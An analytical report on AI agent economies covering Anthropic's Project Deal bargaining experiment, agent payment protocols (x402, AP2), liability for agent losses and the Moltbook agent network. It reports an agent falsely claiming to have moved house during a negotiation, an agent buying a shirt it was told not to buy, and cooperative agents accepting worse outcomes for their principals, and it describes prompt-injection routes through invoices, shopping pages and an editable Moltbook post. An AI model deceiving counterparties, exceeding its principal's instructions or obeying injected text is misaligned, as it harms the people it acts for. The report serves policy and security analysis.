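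The agents met on Slack, the company's messaging system. A program went through them in random order, and each agent in turn could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary language and could not consult their principals, even before closing. (Anthropic notes that it does not recommend using agents this way outside an experiment.)

Afterwards people brought in the goods and swapped them. One participant received the same model of snowboard that he already owned. An agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog falsely claimed that it had just moved house. The claim did no harm, but the agent made it on somebody's behalf during a negotiation.

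### The hidden comparison

Anthropic ran four markets at the same time, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. The participants did not know that the models differed, and they learned which market's deals they would carry out only after a final survey. It was one of the all-Opus markets, so no one actually lost money to a stronger agent. The comparison between the models comes from deals that were over real goods but were never carried out.

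In an ordinary market, people who pay for a better model may also own better things or give clearer instructions, so it would be hard to tell which of these earned them more. Assigning models at random separates the model's effect from these other differences. Chance would also give about half of the participants Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so Anthropic could compare the same person, with the same belongings and instructions, under both models.

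### What the stronger model was worth

People completed about two more deals (2.07) with Opus than with Haiku, a large effect given that the average participant took part in 5.7 deals per market. Opus users may have got to the best deals first rather than adding to total trade. The three markets that did not count averaged 199 deals each, against 186 in the all-Opus market that did, so there is no sign that weaker agents reduced trading overall.

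To compare prices, Anthropic fitted an equation to all 782 deals in the four markets:

price = usual price of the item + effect of the market + 2.68 × S − 2.45 × B.

For the same item, a seller with an Opus agent got $2.68 more than one with a Haiku agent, and a buyer with an Opus agent paid $2.45 less than one with a Haiku agent. Both figures are about a fifth of the median price of $12, or an eighth of the average price of $20.05. These estimates are rough, and the published p-values imply that either effect could plausibly be 50 cents or less, or as large as $4 or $5.

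If both sides have Opus, the two effects nearly cancel, leaving the price only 23 cents higher than if both have Haiku. One side's price advantage comes almost entirely at the other's expense, so each person has a reason to pay for a better model even though prices would barely change if everyone did.

The evidence for a causal effect is stronger for the number of deals than for prices, because only items that sold have a price. Suppose a Haiku agent accepts $8 for a lamp, while an Opus agent holds out for $12 and never finds a buyer. The price data include only the Haiku sale and omit Opus's failure to sell, which makes Opus look better than it was. Anthropic similarly warns that its estimates may be too high if Opus agents found better opportunities. The raw averages are even less reliable. Opus sellers got $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but in the equation, the buyer's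 model accounts for only $2.45 of that $5.55 gap. The rest probably reflects differences in what the buyers bought.

In Anthropic's most striking example, one person bought the same broken folding bicycle from the same owner in two markets. In the all-Opus market, the seller's agent asked for $75, the buyer's offered $55, and they settled on $65. In the other market, where Haiku represented the seller, the bicycle sold for $38. The $27 gap is ten times the average effect for sellers, so few people would have lost this much.

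### What the participants noticed

In the survey, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Some discontent could be missing from these averages, because if 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 unfair to the seller, low ratings from Haiku's buyers and high ratings from its sellers would cancel out. On a separate question about satisfaction, which does not have this problem, Opus scored only 0.22 points higher out of 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

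Participants also ranked the markets by everything they had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

People may still be able to tell the difference. With 28 people, the result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus. If 61 per cent of people in general preferred the Opus result, as in this sample, a survey of this size would detect that preference only about one time in six. Someone could also reasonably prefer the Haiku result. At 5.7 deals each, the price effects add up to roughly $15 a person, which someone might give up to get the item they most wanted.

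### Why complaints would not reveal the loss

Consumer protection partly relies on people reporting that something has gone wrong, but the owner of the bicycle would have had little to report. The buyer's agent had announced that it would pay up to $100. If the owner would have accepted $30, the two sides had $70 to share, and a price of $65 would have given them $35 each. At $38 she would have received only $8 of the $70, but she would still have sold an old bicycle for more than her minimum. Her agent would have followed its instructions, and the buyer need not have deceived anyone.

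She could recognise the loss only if she knew what a better agent would have got, which she could learn only because Anthropic ran the market more than once. The participants saw the results of all four markets side by side before they answered the survey. A real customer would see only one result and have even less reason to suspect a problem.

Many customers would not complain even if they knew, because a $2.45 loss is not worth an hour of their time, though over a million purchases such losses total $2.45 million. It is also unclear who should receive the complaint, since the developer may have openly sold the weaker model as the cheaper one. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, points out that people will see only the outcomes of most dealings between agents, and asks whether someone harmed by them can reach anybody with the authority to remedy the harm.

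Complaints would still reveal some failures, such as a duplicate snowboard or a purchase over budget, so a regulator that relied on them might conclude that agents' main fault was carelessness. To find bargaining losses, it would have to do roughly what Anthropic did and have different models bargain for the same items many times. This is cheaper with software than with people, but it measures a model's average performance. To find out who had already lost money, the regulator would need records of which model represented each side, which a receipt for a bicycle does not include.

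### Whether instructions matter

Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Hard bargaining made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for that, the difference shrank to about $1, which could be due to chance. Aggressive buyers did not pay less.

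People chose these instructions themselves rather than being randomly assigned them, which weakens this comparison. Other evidence suggests that instructions can matter. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) reports on a large competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Agents whose instructions emphasised dominance secured more for themselves in the deals they reached, though dominance had no significant effect on other outcomes, and warmth also helped.

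Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), replaced money with books. Employees in six offices each gave away a book and sent an agent to trade for another. Anthropic then reran the markets dozens of times with other models and instructions, and again found that the model affected the outcome more than the instructions did. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, agents told to be tough still did slightly better, while some cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their principals ranked lower so that everyone would get one.

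Participants in the book market had ranked ten books themselves, so Anthropic could directly measure how well each agent predicted its principal's preferences. After a five-minute chat, the agents put 61 per cent of pairs of books in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their principals, and less because of how they traded. A longer interview might therefore help many people more than a stronger model would.

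### Unequal agents in other experiments

Simulated negotiations had already produced a similar gap. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had agents bargain over real products, including electronics, cars and property. They compared deals between two copies of the strong model DeepSeek-R1 with deals in which a weaker model took one side. Weaker models received about 9.5 per cent less on average as sellers and paid about 2 per cent more as buyers. The average price was over $1.4 million, so a few property deals may dominate both figures.

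The weakest models also made mistakes that a customer could see. Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B went over the buyer's budget 11.8 per cent of the time. Some buying agents revealed a generous budget early and then accepted offers above the listed retail price. All of these models are old, and such blunders have become rarer. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle tier and none for the strongest.

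Liang and Xu's 9,840 simulated negotiations over supply contracts also limit what one can conclude from Project Deal, where both models came from the same company. Within one company's range, the stronger model took more of the gains, but strength was a poor guide when comparing models from different companies. A customer who paid for the highest-scoring model could therefore still get a poor bargainer. Alibaba's best Qwen model was highly capable, but as a seller it kept only 27 per cent of the gains against other companies' best models, while Google's kept 48 per cent.

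In the same experiments, each agent's prompt stated how much value a deal would lose for each side with every round of delay. These figures accounted for 90 per cent of the variation that Liang and Xu could explain in how the parties divided the gains. Telling an agent that it loses little by waiting may therefore help it more than telling it to be aggressive.

### A friendly market

Project Deal's participants were volunteers from one AI company who traded with colleagues and had $100 from their employer to spend. 46 per cent of them said they would pay for such a service, but this is weak evidence about the general public. No business tried to profit from the agents or used the misleading descriptions and hidden instructions that fooled buying agents in Magentic Marketplace. The market was also gentle. The bicycle's seller, for example, asked for only $75 after the buyer's agent had said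 it could spend $100.

Anthropic was also testing its own products, and the finding that a stronger model gets better deals could help it sell stronger models. Random assignment makes bias in the main comparison less likely, and Anthropic also published the weak and insignificant results. An independent replication with models from several companies would still be more useful than another experiment by a developer.

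The results apply only where prices are open to negotiation. Most shops charge everyone the same price, so a better bargainer gains nothing there. But firms routinely bargain over supplies, and Liang and Xu report that Walmart already uses negotiating agents for small contracts with thousands of suppliers.

### Matching agents and disclosing information

*Agentic Inequality* (2025) defines agentic inequality as differences in power and outcomes that arise from unequal access to agents and from differences in their quality and number. Project Deal varied only quality, since everyone had one agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions two remedies proposed by others: a basic agent service for everyone, and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. According to Anthropic's equation, matching agents by ability would remove almost all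 of the price disadvantage. But it would leave each agent with fewer trading partners, which could hurt users of weaker models more than a bad price does.

A simulated labour market gives some support to that worry. In *Diagon* (2026), agents that could see the other side's model family traded much less outside their own. Neither the quality of their work nor their wealth improved as expected.

A marketplace could instead reveal both sides' limits, so that a weak bargainer would at least know how much there was to gain. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested this with ten recent models, mostly pairing each with a copy of itself. They scored each agreement by how evenly it divided the gains:

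score = 4 × (v − p) × (p − c) ÷ (v − c)²,

where v is the most the buyer would pay, c the seller's cost and p the price. An even split scores 1 and a failure to agree scores 0. With limits of $100 and $30, a price of $65 for the bicycle would score 1 and a price of $38 would score 0.40.

When agents knew the exact limits, and not just whether a profitable deal was possible, GPT-6 Sol's average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83, but Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, full disclosure led some models to demand so much that trades failed. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 64.1 per cent of the possible gains, down from 94.6 per cent. It would be safer to give this information to the principals after the sale, when the agents can no longer use it to bargain.

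## Agent payments: what public ledgers and signed records show

The agents in Project Deal never handled money, but agents that shop on the open internet need a way to pay. Companies have built several payment systems for them since 2025, including two that leave different kinds of records. x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase released in May 2025, records every payment on a public blockchain. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) produces signed documents, which the parties to a purchase keep.

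### How software pays for a web request

x402 is named after "402 Payment Required", a reply code that web engineers set aside for online payments in the 1990s but websites hardly ever used. For example, an agent might pay one cent a query for data from a service such as Firecrawl, which copies web pages.

1. The agent asks the service's server for the data.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay.
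3. The agent signs an authorisation to move one cent in USDC, a digital token worth a dollar, and repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. Another company, called a facilitator, checks the signature and submits the transfer to the blockchain. It also pays the network's fee.
5. The server sends the data.

The agent needs no account or card, and no person approves the payment. A card company's fixed fee would be larger than the payment.

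The ledger records the transfer but not the web request. As *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out, an x402 payment therefore looks the same as any other USDC transfer authorised by signature. The ledger also can't show whether the payer was an AI agent or a simple script, or whether the server sent the data.

### Three totals for the same 30 days

In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that AI agents had made $24 million in payments over 30 days, citing data from x402.org. Levine, in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, found only about $3 million for the same period in data from the analytics company Allium. Lucas Shin of Artemis, another analytics company, removed suspected wash trades and got $1.6 million. Levine's low figure is more credible because he is a partner at a16z crypto, which invests in cryptocurrency companies and would benefit if people thought the market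 was large.

Much of the disagreement is about which transfers to count, even before anyone checks for wash trading. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured payments over the 280 days to 23 June 2026 on Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 activity. Their total depended heavily on which transfers they counted.

| What to count | Total |
|---|---|
| All USDC sent by any address that ever relayed a signed payment | $42.3 billion |
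| All USDC transfers made by signed authorisation | $772 million |
| Those relayed by known x402 facilitators | $44.1 million |
| Those not provably fictitious | $20.3 million |
| Those from payers with no visible link to the recipient, to a service in the main x402 catalogue | $187,861 |

The $24 million figure for a single month looks far too high beside other totals. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) reports $52.7 million on three blockchains over x402's first sixteen months, so that one month would account for nearly half the total. The $24 million figure is probably based on a looser definition.

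### How a wash-trade filter works

Operators have a reason to pay themselves, because public rankings order services by number of payments. Doing so also costs them very little. Ling and colleagues estimate that the network fees for all 136.7 million payments in their study totalled about $355,583, or a quarter of a cent each, and the facilitators paid those fees.

The simplest filter flags wallets that pay themselves. In November 2025 three wallets did this about 27 million times, then stopped within the same two seconds. A better filter also flags money that returns to its sender through other wallets. One operator sent $40 or $50 to each of 337 wallets, which then made 31.6 million payments to a single address. Of the $415,765 that arrived there, 98 per cent went back to the original funder, and the operator spent $6,917 to look like one of the busiest services on the network.

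Filters for fictitious payments in other markets look for round amounts, regular timing and other signs of automation. These signs are of little use here because a genuine agent may pay the same small price all day. Ling and colleagues therefore checked whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets, which they identified mainly by a shared source of funds. They classed 21.2 per cent of payments, accounting for 54.1 per cent of the value, as fictitious because the payer paid itself or no money left the group. Another 63.8 per cent of payments stayed within a group that some money did leave. Only 15 per cent went to someone with no visible link to the payer.

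Some payments in the middle category may come from real customers, because a company that holds wallets for its customers would also fund them from one account. The $187,861 figure excludes any genuine service that never joined the catalogue. The true figure for independent trade could be anywhere between $187,861 and $20.3 million, and the ledger alone is not enough to narrow the range.

### A public ledger and a secret filter

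According to Jun's *x402 on Polygon* (2026), Artemis keeps its filter's rules private because operators could use them to avoid detection. The rules published by x402station (2026), a monitoring site, show that this risk is real. They flag any service that reports at least 1,000 calls from only one or two payers, or at least 20,000 calls per payer. An operator who read them could make 19,999 payments from each of three wallets, and nearly 60,000 fake payments would pass both tests. The site warns that its method proves nothing and cannot detect links between wallets.

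If Artemis keeps its filtering rules secret, outsiders can't reproduce its $1.6 million figure, even though every payment behind it is public. Artemis also keeps refining the rules, so outsiders can't tell whether a change in its figures comes from the market or from the rules.

Jun describes 30 new wallets that began making one-cent payments on the Polygon blockchain on 18 January 2026, nearly all to the same address. They made about 1.93 million payments, then almost stopped on 1 February. Artemis counted some 2.2 million payments on Polygon as real in that fortnight, slightly more than Jun found there in total, so its filter had apparently accepted the payments from these wallets. The address belonged to a platform that sells social media data to agents. The payments might have been a large-scale test of the platform or an attempt to inflate its numbers, and Jun could not tell which from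 the ledger. They were worth only about $19,000 in total, so they affect a count of transactions much more than a total in dollars.

Artemis could make its filter checkable without making it useless by publishing each set of rules once it had replaced them, or by letting a public auditor inspect the current ones in confidence. Rules that are hard to evade are also safer to publish. To get past the test that Ling and colleagues used, an operator would have to give the money away or disguise where its wallets' funds came from. Ling and colleagues plan to release their data and code.

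Newer estimates still put the market in the tens of millions of dollars at most. Visa, which is building services for agents, paid for a study with Artemis that found $15.0 million in x402 payments up to April 2026. Visa's summary puts the average payment at a fraction of a cent, but its totals imply about 14 cents. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports a later figure of $19 million from the same partners, with about 4,000 wallets responsible for 90 per cent of the spending. Both totals depend on how Artemis filtered the payment data.

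Hodge works for TRM Labs, which sells blockchain monitoring, and he argues that agent payments need more of it. He does outline his tests, however. He removed self-payments, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He estimated that between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent of this came from AI agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over sixteen months. His tests count only payers whose amounts vary, so they miss any agent that keeps buying one service at a fixed price.

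### What AP2 records

AP2 is meant for purchases that resemble ordinary online shopping, including by card. Its central document is the mandate, a signed statement whose signature becomes invalid if anyone alters the text. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases that an agent completes while its user is away. AP2's overview gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. This purchase would leave three sets of records.

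1. **What the customer allowed.** The agent writes down the conditions as it understands them. A screen that does not run on a language model shows them to the customer, who approves them. This creates two "open" mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment, which only that agent can use.
2. **What the agent chose.** The seller signs an order for, say, two seats in block 214 at a total of $960. The agent then signs two "closed" mandates that accept the order and the payment. Both contain a hash of the order, a short code that would change if anyone altered the order, so nobody can attach the mandates to a different one.
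3. **What the customer paid.** The seller and the payment companies check the closed mandates against the customer's conditions. The seller then issues a receipt for the order, and its payment processor issues one for the payment.

A customer who is present approves the final order directly, so no open mandates are needed.

### A disputed purchase

Suppose block 214 turns out to be at the back of the hall and the customer wants a refund. The signatures establish quite a lot.

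| Record | Who signed it | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Open mandates | The customer, or a trusted agent provider after the customer's approval | The customer authorised this agent under these conditions |
| Order | The seller | The seller offered these seats at this price |
| Closed mandates | The agent | The agent accepted this order and payment |
| Receipts | The seller and its payment processor | They accepted the order and the payment |

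If the tickets had cost $1,100, the records would settle the dispute, because the price would be over the limit. The location of the seats is harder to check, because a computer can enforce "close to the main stage" only if someone has turned it into a precise rule, such as a list of acceptable blocks. If the mandate contained only the number of tickets and the maximum price, every check would succeed. The customer approved that mandate but may not have noticed that it left out the location.

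The signatures also can't show why the agent chose those seats. It might have misread the seating plan, the seller's website might have described the seats falsely, or someone might have hidden an instruction on the site to choose block 214. The mandates and receipts would be the same in all three cases. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) found that version 0.2 still leaves this gap, which *Whispers of Wealth* had exposed in the first version.

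To tell the three explanations apart, an investigator would need the customer's original request and the pages as the agent saw them. AP2's designers want to keep users' conversations with their agents private, which is reasonable but makes this evidence harder to get. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not specify how long companies must keep the mandates or how anyone would retrieve them for a dispute.

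Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a case where AP2 would help more. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. A seller that required an AP2 mandate should refuse the order because the customer never approved a purchase, while a seller that relied on a login permission from weeks earlier would accept it. A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require such agents to keep real-time records, but would not expressly require companies to link their records.

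### Known weaknesses

Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high-risk in at least one of the five system designs they considered. Many of the threats arise before anyone signs, when false product data, messages or results from software tools can mislead the agent. Several agents might also try to use the same authorisation at once. In a marketplace, the business named in the mandate may differ from the one that supplies the goods. The researchers found no complete public system, so they demonstrated the high-risk attacks on one they had built themselves. Their work therefore does not show how often such attacks happen.

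With x402, the buyer has to trust the facilitator. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) notes that the protocol does not force a facilitator to act correctly and gives the buyer no way to check whether it has. The attacks it describes cover every stage from finding a service to receiving the result. Payment and delivery are also separate, so one can happen without the other.

### Who bears the loss

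A court cannot order software to pay damages, so the loss falls on the customer, a bank, the seller or a company behind the agent. Payment laws protect people best when a stranger uses their account without permission. They are much less clear when an agent has permission but misuses it, or when a fraudster deceives the agent.

In the United States, a debit card customer who promptly reports a stolen card loses at most $50. However, federal rules generally do not treat a transfer as unauthorised if it was made by someone the customer gave access to, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. If the same applies to software, the customer pays even when the agent ignores its instructions. Credit card holders also lose at most $50 to unauthorised use, and they can dispute charges for goods that never arrive or are not as agreed. The ticket buyer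 would have a better case with a credit card if the seller had misdescribed the seats, but perhaps not if the agent had misread the seating plan.

RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* gives the example of a small British business that lets an agent pay invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that gives new bank details. UK banks must refund payments that the customer did not consent to, but consent can be given in advance, so the bank may argue that the owner consented by setting up the agent. Since October 2024 banks must also refund many victims who were tricked into making a bank transfer themselves. Those rules refer to deceiving "a consumer", and it is unclear whether deceiving the consumer's software counts, so the owner could be denied a refund under both sets of rules.

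European Union law also makes refunds depend on consent. The bank has to show that the customer authorised a disputed payment, and its record that someone used the card or login is not necessarily enough. UK law has the same rule. A valid AP2 signature would therefore be evidence of consent, but not conclusive proof. Current EU rules give people who were deceived into authorising a payment no general right to a refund. New rules, provisionally agreed in November 2025, would give a right to a refund to victims of fraudsters who pose as their bank, but this would not help someone whose agent had paid a fake shop.

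US banks don't want to bear the risk of agent payments. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase were limiting or blocking outside agents by October 2026, and that Bank of America wanted a person to approve money leaving an account. Banks have another reason to keep agents out, which is that agents could move deposits that earn no interest into accounts that pay some. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in such deposits.

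In November Citi changed its terms so that anything an outside agent does with a customer's account counts as the customer's own act, even if the agent was hacked, according to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). Several other large banks have adopted similar terms. *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state is examining whether such terms are unfair. They may also be partly unenforceable, because federal law does not let customers sign away their rights over electronic transfers.

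Sellers often bear the cost when a customer successfully disputes an online card payment, so they benefit from proof that the customer agreed to it. PayPal, which sells payment services to them, promotes mandates as stronger protection in disputes. Customers could lose money as a result, because a seller with a complete set of valid mandates might win a dispute even if a third party had deceived the customer's agent.

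US consumer groups such as the National Consumer Law Center have long argued that banks should refund customers whom fraudsters trick into paying. The same argument would apply to customers whose agents are tricked. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports a New York enforcement attorney's view that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions. Providers would object that many instructions are vague, and that they can't insure every customer against a disappointing purchase. But the provider is usually the only company that could have kept both the original request and the text the agent read. Making the provider liable unless it produced these records would give it a strong reason to keep them.

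None of this helps much with x402, where there is usually no bank or card company to ask for a refund. Once the transfer is on the blockchain, the buyer gets the money back only if the recipient chooses to return it.

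## Moltbook and Emergence World: agent populations left to run

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, and Emergence World, a simulated town, are populations of agents more than markets. They are relevant to agent economies because agents that buy and sell also read each other's messages, hold their owners' passwords and react to what other agents do. Both became well-known examples of emergent behaviour, but the evidence from Moltbook is poor because outsiders can see what an account did but not whether an agent, a script or a person was behind it. x402 payments are hard to interpret for a similar reason.

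### A database open to everyone

Moltbook is a discussion site like Reddit where agents post in topic communities, comment and vote. The agents run on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to its owner's files, messages and accounts. OpenClaw activates an agent at set intervals, and Moltbook provides a file instructing agents to visit the site every four hours or more.

On 31 January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's entire database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database contained 1.5 million access tokens, each enough to take over an account, as well as 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. In some of the conversations, agents had shared keys to OpenAI accounts in plain text. Moltbook's founder had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code. Wiz traced the flaw to a single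 configuration setting. The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the flaw independently. Moltbook fixed the last vulnerability a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted the company.

The ability to change posts was more dangerous than the leak. Wiz confirmed this ability by editing a live post. An attacker could have put a prompt injection into a popular post, and every agent that read it would have received the same instruction. This could have directly caused correlated behaviour without a flaw in any of the agents' own computers.

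Add-ons called "skills", which OpenClaw users install to extend their agents, were another danger because anyone could publish them in a public catalogue. In early February 2026 the security company Koi checked 2,857 skills and found that 341, about one in eight, were malicious. Most of these included instructions to install a supposedly required program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Owners could therefore lose money they had given an agent to spend.

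### Who wrote the posts?

The database listed about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents each. Anyone could register accounts in bulk, and a person could post as an agent by sending a simple web request. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that weak verification and the exposed tokens together made it possible to impersonate agents on a large scale. One owner's accounts could look independent to other agents, as the fake car sellers did in Agent Bazaar.

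Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate agents acting alone from agents that people were prompting. An agent that wakes on a timer should post at regular intervals, while a person intervenes at odd times. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap.

Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent had a CoV below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy. Another 54.8 per cent had one above 1, which Li took as a sign of human influence, and the rest were in between.

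These percentages are less informative than they look, because an agent can post irregularly without human intervention. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time. Its CoV is then √(1 − p), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts on more than three-quarters of its visits. If it posts on half of them, its CoV is 0.71 and it falls into the unclear group. A single long interruption can raise the CoV further. An otherwise regular agent with nine gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours has a CoV of about 1.5, which would put it in the human-influenced group.

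Li's main check used a shutdown after the security breach, when every owner had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular accounts made up 87.7 per cent of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, and Li reads this as people returning first. Li contradicts this elsewhere in the paper by attributing a surge of regular accounts over the following days to timer-driven agents resuming before people did. Li also gives the length of the shutdown as about 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart.

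The posts that made Moltbook famous included claims of consciousness, manifestos against humanity and a religion called Crustafarianism. Li traced six such themes to the first account that posted each one. None was clearly autonomous, but Li could classify the timing of only four of the accounts. If 15.3 per cent of accounts are autonomous, a random sample of four would contain no autonomous accounts about half the time, so the result is weak evidence that people invented these themes. Better evidence comes from researchers who found that some of the most widely shared screenshots traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

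The clearest sign of manipulation was four accounts that wrote 32.4 per cent of the comments Li first collected, nearly all on 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically twelve seconds apart. The most likely explanation is a single operator with a script, although the four accounts' comments varied more than those of other accounts.

### Comparing Moltbook with human forums

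De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed Moltbook from its launch to 6 October 2026. They collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 active agents, about 12 per cent of the 1.5 million registered. The number of agents active each week peaked at nearly 124,000 around the launch and later fell by more than 90 per cent.

The table combines their main results with Li's figure for returned comments and a figure from *Behind the Prompt* (2026) for activity across communities.

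| Pattern | Moltbook | Human sites |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per post | A small share of posts attracts most comments | The same |
| Direct replies to a post | Grow in proportion to the discussion | The same |
| Growth in comments as a post ages | Slows roughly in proportion to age | The same |
| Upvotes if a discussion has ten times as many comments | About 6 times as many | About 10 times as many |
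| Commenting links that go both ways | 1.09% | 20–30% |
| Accounts active in more than one community | 27.9% | About 7.5% |

The best-established difference is in upvotes. On Moltbook, upvotes grow as the number of comments to the power of 0.79, compared with about 1 on Reddit. De Marzo and colleagues tested whether downvotes, the author's standing, contentious topics or an early end to voting could explain the gap, but none did, and the cause remains unknown.

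Li's figure for returned comments is less reliable because the data included only 11.6 per cent of the comments written in the period. When two agents commented on each other's posts, one of the two comments would often be missing. Still, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) also found that agents barely adapted to one another and that no agent's influence lasted long.

*Behind the Prompt* also reports that Moltbook breaks the "90-9-1" rule, under which 90 per cent of a forum's members only read, 9 per cent post occasionally and 1 per cent write most of the content. In its data, only 39 per cent of agents had posted at most once. But most registered accounts never posted or commented, and counting them as silent readers would make the split much more like a human forum's.

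Spam is a problem for all of these comparisons. De Marzo and colleagues excluded 33,578 posts that bots had flooded with repetitive comments. These were less than 1 per cent of all posts but held about 10 million comments, half of all the comments collected. The results on how discussions branch and fade also exclude any post with 100 or more comments, so they describe ordinary discussions on Moltbook, not the popular ones that attracted attention outside it.

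### Why unknown authorship matters

Nobody can establish that an outcome was emergent without knowing what the agents were told to do. On Moltbook, outsiders cannot see the instructions that owners give their agents. A post that founds a religion could be part of an emergent outcome only if the agent came up with the idea after reading other agents' posts, but the post would look the same if the owner had written it or asked the agent for a religion.

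Moltbook's own instructions could also have shaped what agents posted. Its instruction file suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today", and before the shutdown, 17.2 per cent of posts used the phrase "my human" or similar language. Thousands of agents that read the same file could write similar posts without influencing each other, so the similarity need not reflect a shared culture.

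*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) acknowledges this problem. The most active account in its data published 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes, which suggests that a program was posting. But the study did not verify that every account was non-human, and it had no similar human forum to compare with Moltbook. It could therefore describe the posts but not show which patterns were peculiar to agents. Public posts alone cannot settle whether anything emerged on Moltbook.

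Even the similarities with human forums may come more from the site's design than from the agents. Evidence for this comes from a public wiki that thousands of AI agents began editing in June 2026 to help one another through a timed test. Nobody had asked them to cooperate. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) uses the wiki's records of what each agent wrote and what it could have seen beforehand to test how much of the agents' behaviour was imitation.

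A very simple rule was enough to reproduce how agents gathered on a few pages. In the model, each agent starts a new page 26 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one at random from the last 100 edits. The model predicts that 8.4 per cent of pages attract at least ten agents, and the real figure was 9.7 per cent. Agents in the model gather on some pages because recently edited pages are easier to find, not because they prefer popular ones.

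The agents copied wording in a similar way. When two forms of a term competed, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of the test, the probability of an agent writing the first form was

a + (1 − a − b) × s,

where s is that form's share of the uses already on the page, and a and b are the probabilities that the agent writes the first or second form regardless of what it sees. For terms coined on the wiki, a and b added up to 0.09 on average, so 91 per cent of the weight was on what earlier agents had written. Whoever writes first therefore has a large influence on everyone who follows. In a market, a dishonest seller could exploit this by getting in early with a few reviews.

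This is much stronger evidence of an emergent outcome than anything from Moltbook. Researchers could compare each choice with what was visible at the time, and the agents' operator had not set up the wiki or told them to use it.

### Loans and favours under scarcity

An experiment can remove the doubt about authorship. Zhang and Shang (*AI Agent Economics*, August 2026) put six identical agents in a small world and recorded everything they did for up to 25 days. The agents ran on GPT or DeepSeek models. They could talk, vote and give each other energy, but nobody assigned them to be buyers or sellers or told them how to deal with one another.

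Each agent started with 38 units of energy and used 3 a day to stay alive, plus 0.08 every time it called its model. Even an agent that did nothing would run out on day 13. The only way to gain more was to solve one of three cybersecurity puzzles offered each day, which gave 14, 22 or 34 units. In the 12 main worlds, the agents solved 62 puzzles and gained 944 units.

The agents made 86 transfers in these worlds, including gifts and loans. Of the 34 transfers to agents with too little energy for the next daily charge, 32 gave the recipient enough to cover it. Exchange therefore arose without a script, but on a small scale. The transfers totalled 135 units of energy, less than 4 per cent of all the energy the agents had started with or earned, and two of the 12 worlds had no transfers.

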